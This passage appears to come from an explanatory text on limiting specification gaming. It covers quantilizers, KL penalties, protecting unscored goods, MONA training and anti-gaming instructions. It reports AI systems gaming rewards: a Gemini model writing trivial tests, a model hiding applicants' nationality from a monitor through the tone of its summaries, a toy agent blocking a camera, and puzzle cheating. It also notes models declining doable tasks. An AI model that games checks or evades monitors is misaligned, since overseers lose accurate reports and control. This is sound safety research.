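A small amount of selection provides most of the gain. Moving from imitation to q = 0.1 adds 1.75 standard deviations, while moving from 0.1 to 0.01 adds only 0.92. Each step multiplies the worst-case risk by ten. If the base policy's hidden costs average 0.1 standard deviations, keeping roughly the top fifth gives the best guaranteed total.

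The guarantee depends on how the base policy behaves. Suppose a coding model cheats in one attempt out of 100, and its cheats always get full marks while its honest programs never do. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 that uses this model as its base policy will always cheat.

The bound also assumes that every hidden effect is harmful. If the base policy's actions have hidden harms and benefits that cancel out, the average hidden effect is zero, but the high-scoring tenth could still contain only harmful actions.

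Using a quantilizer separately at each step of a long task can greatly increase the risk of disaster. Suppose a disaster requires six particular steps, and the base policy takes each one time in ten, so it completes all six once in a million attempts. A quantilizer that keeps the top tenth of actions at every step could make the disaster certain. One that ranks whole plans and keeps the top tenth would cause it at most once in 100,000 attempts.

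A quantilizer gives up rare, brilliant solutions. AlphaGo estimated that a human would play move 37 about one time in 10,000. A quantilizer that started from human play, with q = 0.01, would choose it at most 1 per cent of the time, however highly the value function rated it.

### Staying close to the base policy

Developers of language models more often use a KL penalty, which sets no firm limit on any single action. Another common method is early stopping, which means ending training or the search before it has gone as far as it could.

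Marklund and colleagues, who derived the bound on how many bits a safe objective needs, also prove a more hopeful theorem, which they call Goldilocks' Law. It describes an agent that chooses a mix of policies, P, to maximise

λ × expected proxy reward − KL divergence of P from P₀.

Here λ is the optimisation pressure, and P₀ is an even mix of the policies that would do best for an agent that knew nothing about its environment or about what people want. The theorem applies when some of those policies sometimes turn out better than others. In that case, for any budget of information, however small, there is a proxy within that budget and a positive λ that together leave people better off than under P₀.

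Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely plans. Of these, 8,999 are ordinary, with a proxy score and true value of 0, and 1,000 are good, with a proxy score and true value of 1. The last plan has a proxy score of 2 but a true value of −20. As the optimisation pressure, λ, increases, the average proxy score keeps rising. The average true value is 0.10 with no optimisation pressure, and it rises to 0.22 when λ is 1, 0.38 when λ is 2 and 0.41 when λ is 3. It then falls to −0.08 when λ is 4, which is worse than not optimising at all, and to −1.63 when λ is 5.

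The theorem proves that a good setting exists but not how to find it. A developer who raised λ one step at a time and watched only the proxy would see no reason to stop at 3. Early stopping has the same problem. In the Wall task, the planner did much better after 11 rounds than after 60, but Tian and colleagues knew this only because they ran every round's plan in a simulator.

A KL penalty can also fail completely if the scores have heavy tails. It has another weakness when the base policy is a model trained to imitate people. Developers want the trained model to stay close to what people would do, but the penalty measures its distance from a prediction of what people would do. In a situation that nobody has been in, the base policy has little relevant training data, so it has to give some probability to many strange actions.

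Suppose the predictor assigns a destructive action a probability of one in a million in an ordinary week and one in 100 during a crisis unlike anything in its training data. Making that action certain adds 13.8 nats to the penalty in the ordinary week but only 4.6 in the crisis. If the action earns enough reward, the agent could gain by bringing about unfamiliar situations. Once the agent has started to behave oddly, a good predictor will assign a high probability to more odd behaviour, so each later step adds little to the penalty. A quantilizer built on the same predictor has the same problem, because it limits each action's probability to a multiple of the predictor's probability, not of the probability that a real person would take that action.

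Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that limiting a system's capability also limits how much good it can do. As a possible way round this, they suggest letting an agent keep learning what people want while it works, through feedback, questions and observation of the world.

### Protecting what the score leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies in the model they used to prove that optimising an incomplete objective can do unlimited damage. One prevents the robot from changing anything its objective doesn't include. The other lets the owner revise the objective while the robot works.

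In the earlier example with four goods and square-root utility, the owner starts with 4 units in A and 32 in each of the others, for a utility of 18.97. Optimising a proxy that included only A and B reduced this to 14.14. If the robot has to leave C and D alone, it splits the remaining 36 units equally between A and B, which raises utility from 18.97 to 19.80, close to the maximum of 20.

The general result holds because, if everything outside the proxy stays fixed and the proxy assigns the right value to the goods it counts, any improvement in the proxy is an equal improvement in utility. However, the robot can't make worthwhile trades with the protected goods. If the proxy counted only A, the robot could do nothing, because all 100 units are already in use.

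In practice, it is hard to tell a robot to leave alone the many things that nobody has listed. Researchers have tried to avoid needing a list by penalising changes to the world in general, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect that to remain hard to do reliably.

Their second remedy has the owner inspect the world at regular intervals and then keep the objective, replace it or switch the robot off. In the worst case, the robot could make progress on the proxy by raising A a tiny amount while destroying a great deal of B. The owner can be sure of avoiding a loss only by switching the robot off immediately, which gains nothing.

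A better guarantee is possible if the robot is efficient, meaning that it never wastes resources and reduces an omitted good only to increase a counted one. The owner then has to make the proxy count the goods that currently add the most utility per unit. At the start, another unit of A adds about 0.25 and another unit of any other good adds about 0.09, so the proxy should count A. Small efficient steps then make the owner better off until another unit of A adds no more utility than another unit of the next good.

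The robot must also move units slowly relative to how often people inspect its work. Suppose it moves 20 units into A between inspections, taking them equally from the other three goods. It could go from 20 units in A, where utility is 19.96, to 40, where utility is 19.74, before anyone could step in.

Combining the two remedies gives the strongest result. At each inspection, the owner lets the robot trade only between the good that adds the most utility per extra unit and the good that adds the least. In the example, the robot first evens out A and B at 18 units each, then A and C at 25, and finally B and D at 25. Utility reaches its maximum of 20 after three rounds, although each objective included only two goods.

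Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this always approaches the best possible outcome, given diminishing returns and some technical conditions. But the owner must know at every inspection which goods matter most and least, and the robot must not interfere with the inspections. Neither the speed condition nor the efficiency condition helps an owner who never realised that the flowers mattered.

### Shortening the planning horizon

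A system can also misbehave by taking one step in order to profit from a later one. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a way of training agents at Google DeepMind that removes the incentive to do this. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives each action credit for

reward now + expected later rewards.

MONA, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, replaces this with

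reward now + an overseer's approval.

The overseer judges in advance how useful each action will be for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn long plans, but only ones whose steps look sensible to the overseer. The agent gets no extra reward when a strategy succeeds for reasons the overseer doesn't understand.

In the first of three experiments, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for tests that were correct, whether or not they covered the whole problem. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very simple tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, which made the code trivial to write. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on held-out tests. With MONA, which used the same rewards, the measured reward was lower and the code was better.

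In the second experiment, the model had to rewrite each loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the rewritten text alone. The researchers had arranged for nationality to predict the right answer every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

The model trained in the ordinary way scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet the monitor found almost nothing. The model had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. For example, when the researchers changed a Welsh applicant to an English one, the summary described the same finances more doubtfully. The MONA model got roughly the best score possible without using nationality, and changing the applicant's nationality made little difference to its results.

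The third was a small simulated world in which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. An agent that planned many steps ahead used one box to block the camera, then pushed both boxes into the hole for double the reward. An agent trained with MONA didn't do this. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent needed a longer planning horizon to do the task at all, but even with very noisy approval, a range of horizons let it do the task well without cheating.

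The source of the approval was crucial. In one version of the loan task, the researchers based approval on the decisions a fixed copy of the model would make from the summary. The agent soon learned to influence that copy through the summary's tone, and nationality affected the decisions again. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the overseer should judge whether a plan seems good without looking at how it turns out.

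MONA doesn't prevent a cheat that takes only one step. In the programming task, the agent could still write code that recognised each test and returned the stored answer. This is a serious gap because many recorded cheats take only one step, including the false C compiler in SpecBench. The agent also has a reason to make its current action look better than it is. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to keep each step small enough for a person to judge accurately, and to combine MONA with better ways of checking single steps.

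The evidence comes from two-step tasks with one language model and from a toy world, which is a small test for a method aimed at long plans. The drawback is clearer, since an agent trained this way would probably never play move 37, which human experts would not have approved beforehand. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advised in January 2025 against using MONA for the systems of the time, whose potential for harm they considered limited. The attack on Hugging Face came eighteen months later.

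### Telling the system not to

The easiest remedy is to tell the model not to game the task. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues added such an instruction to each of their eight settings. For example, models were told not to tailor code to the tests, or to send every customer the rating link regardless of how the conversation went. Gaming became less common in every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had rarely gamed before. It fell almost to zero in the sales setting but much less in the coding settings.

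Those instructions named the exact trick the researchers were measuring. Users can't name a loophole nobody has thought of, so the researchers expect such instructions to work less well outside the laboratory.

Roth and colleagues tested more general wording on five models and three puzzles. One set of prompts only told the model to win. Another also told it to follow the rules, and a third told it to avoid hacks and unintended behaviour. Cheating fell from each version to the next in all five models, but never to zero. Raising the stakes had little effect. Even when told that another model would replace them if they lost, the models didn't cheat much more, and Claude and Gemini cheated less.

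The general prompts are more useful for unstated rules, because their writer doesn't have to foresee the loophole. They depend on the model recognising what is unintended and being motivated to avoid it. The agents in the OpenAI incident knowingly broke a clear rule, so an instruction is weak protection when the score rewards ignoring it.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also let models opt out of impossible tasks. In the data-entry setting, they told the model to skip any task it couldn't complete. Only 7 per cent of Grok's attempts involved gaming, and fewer than 3 per cent of any other model's. In two coding settings with a faulty test, they let the model end the session without submitting code, which worked less well. Across the three settings, gaming fell sharply in the OpenAI and xAI models but stayed about the same or rose slightly in the others.

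Giving a model the option to decline a task can reduce the useful work it does, since it may give up too soon. Suppose 100 of 1,000 tasks are impossible. The option cuts cheating on those from 50 per cent to 10 per cent, but the model also gives up on 5 per cent of the 900 tasks it could have done. The user avoids 40 false solutions and loses 45 real ones. That may well be worthwhile, because the user knows which tasks the model declined and can pass them to someone else, whereas a false solution can go unnoticed.

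### What happens to a useful shortcut

These remedies differ most in how they treat a good solution that nobody expected. Suppose the garden has three routes. Crossing the flowers takes 8 steps, crossing a strip of gravel takes 10 and following the couriers' path takes 12. The couriers avoid the gravel only out of habit, so the owner would like the 10-step route.

| Limit on the search | Route the robot takes |
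|---|---|
| Ban on crossing flowers | 10 steps, if the owner thought of the flowers |
| Permission to use only the path | 12 steps |
| Any route of 12 steps or fewer | Any of the three |
| Quantilizer based on the couriers' routes | Almost always 12 steps |
| KL penalty for departing from the couriers' routes | 12 steps if the penalty is strong, 8 if it is weak |
| No changes to anything the score omits | 10 steps, or 12 if footprints in the gravel count as a change |
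| Approval from the owner in advance | 10 steps, if the owner notices the flowers and doesn't mind the gravel |
| Instruction to treat the garden with care | 10 steps, if the robot can tell which of the couriers' habits matter |

No strength of KL penalty makes the gravel route the most likely choice, because a model of the couriers would assign both unfamiliar routes the same low probability, and the route across the flowers always scores better.
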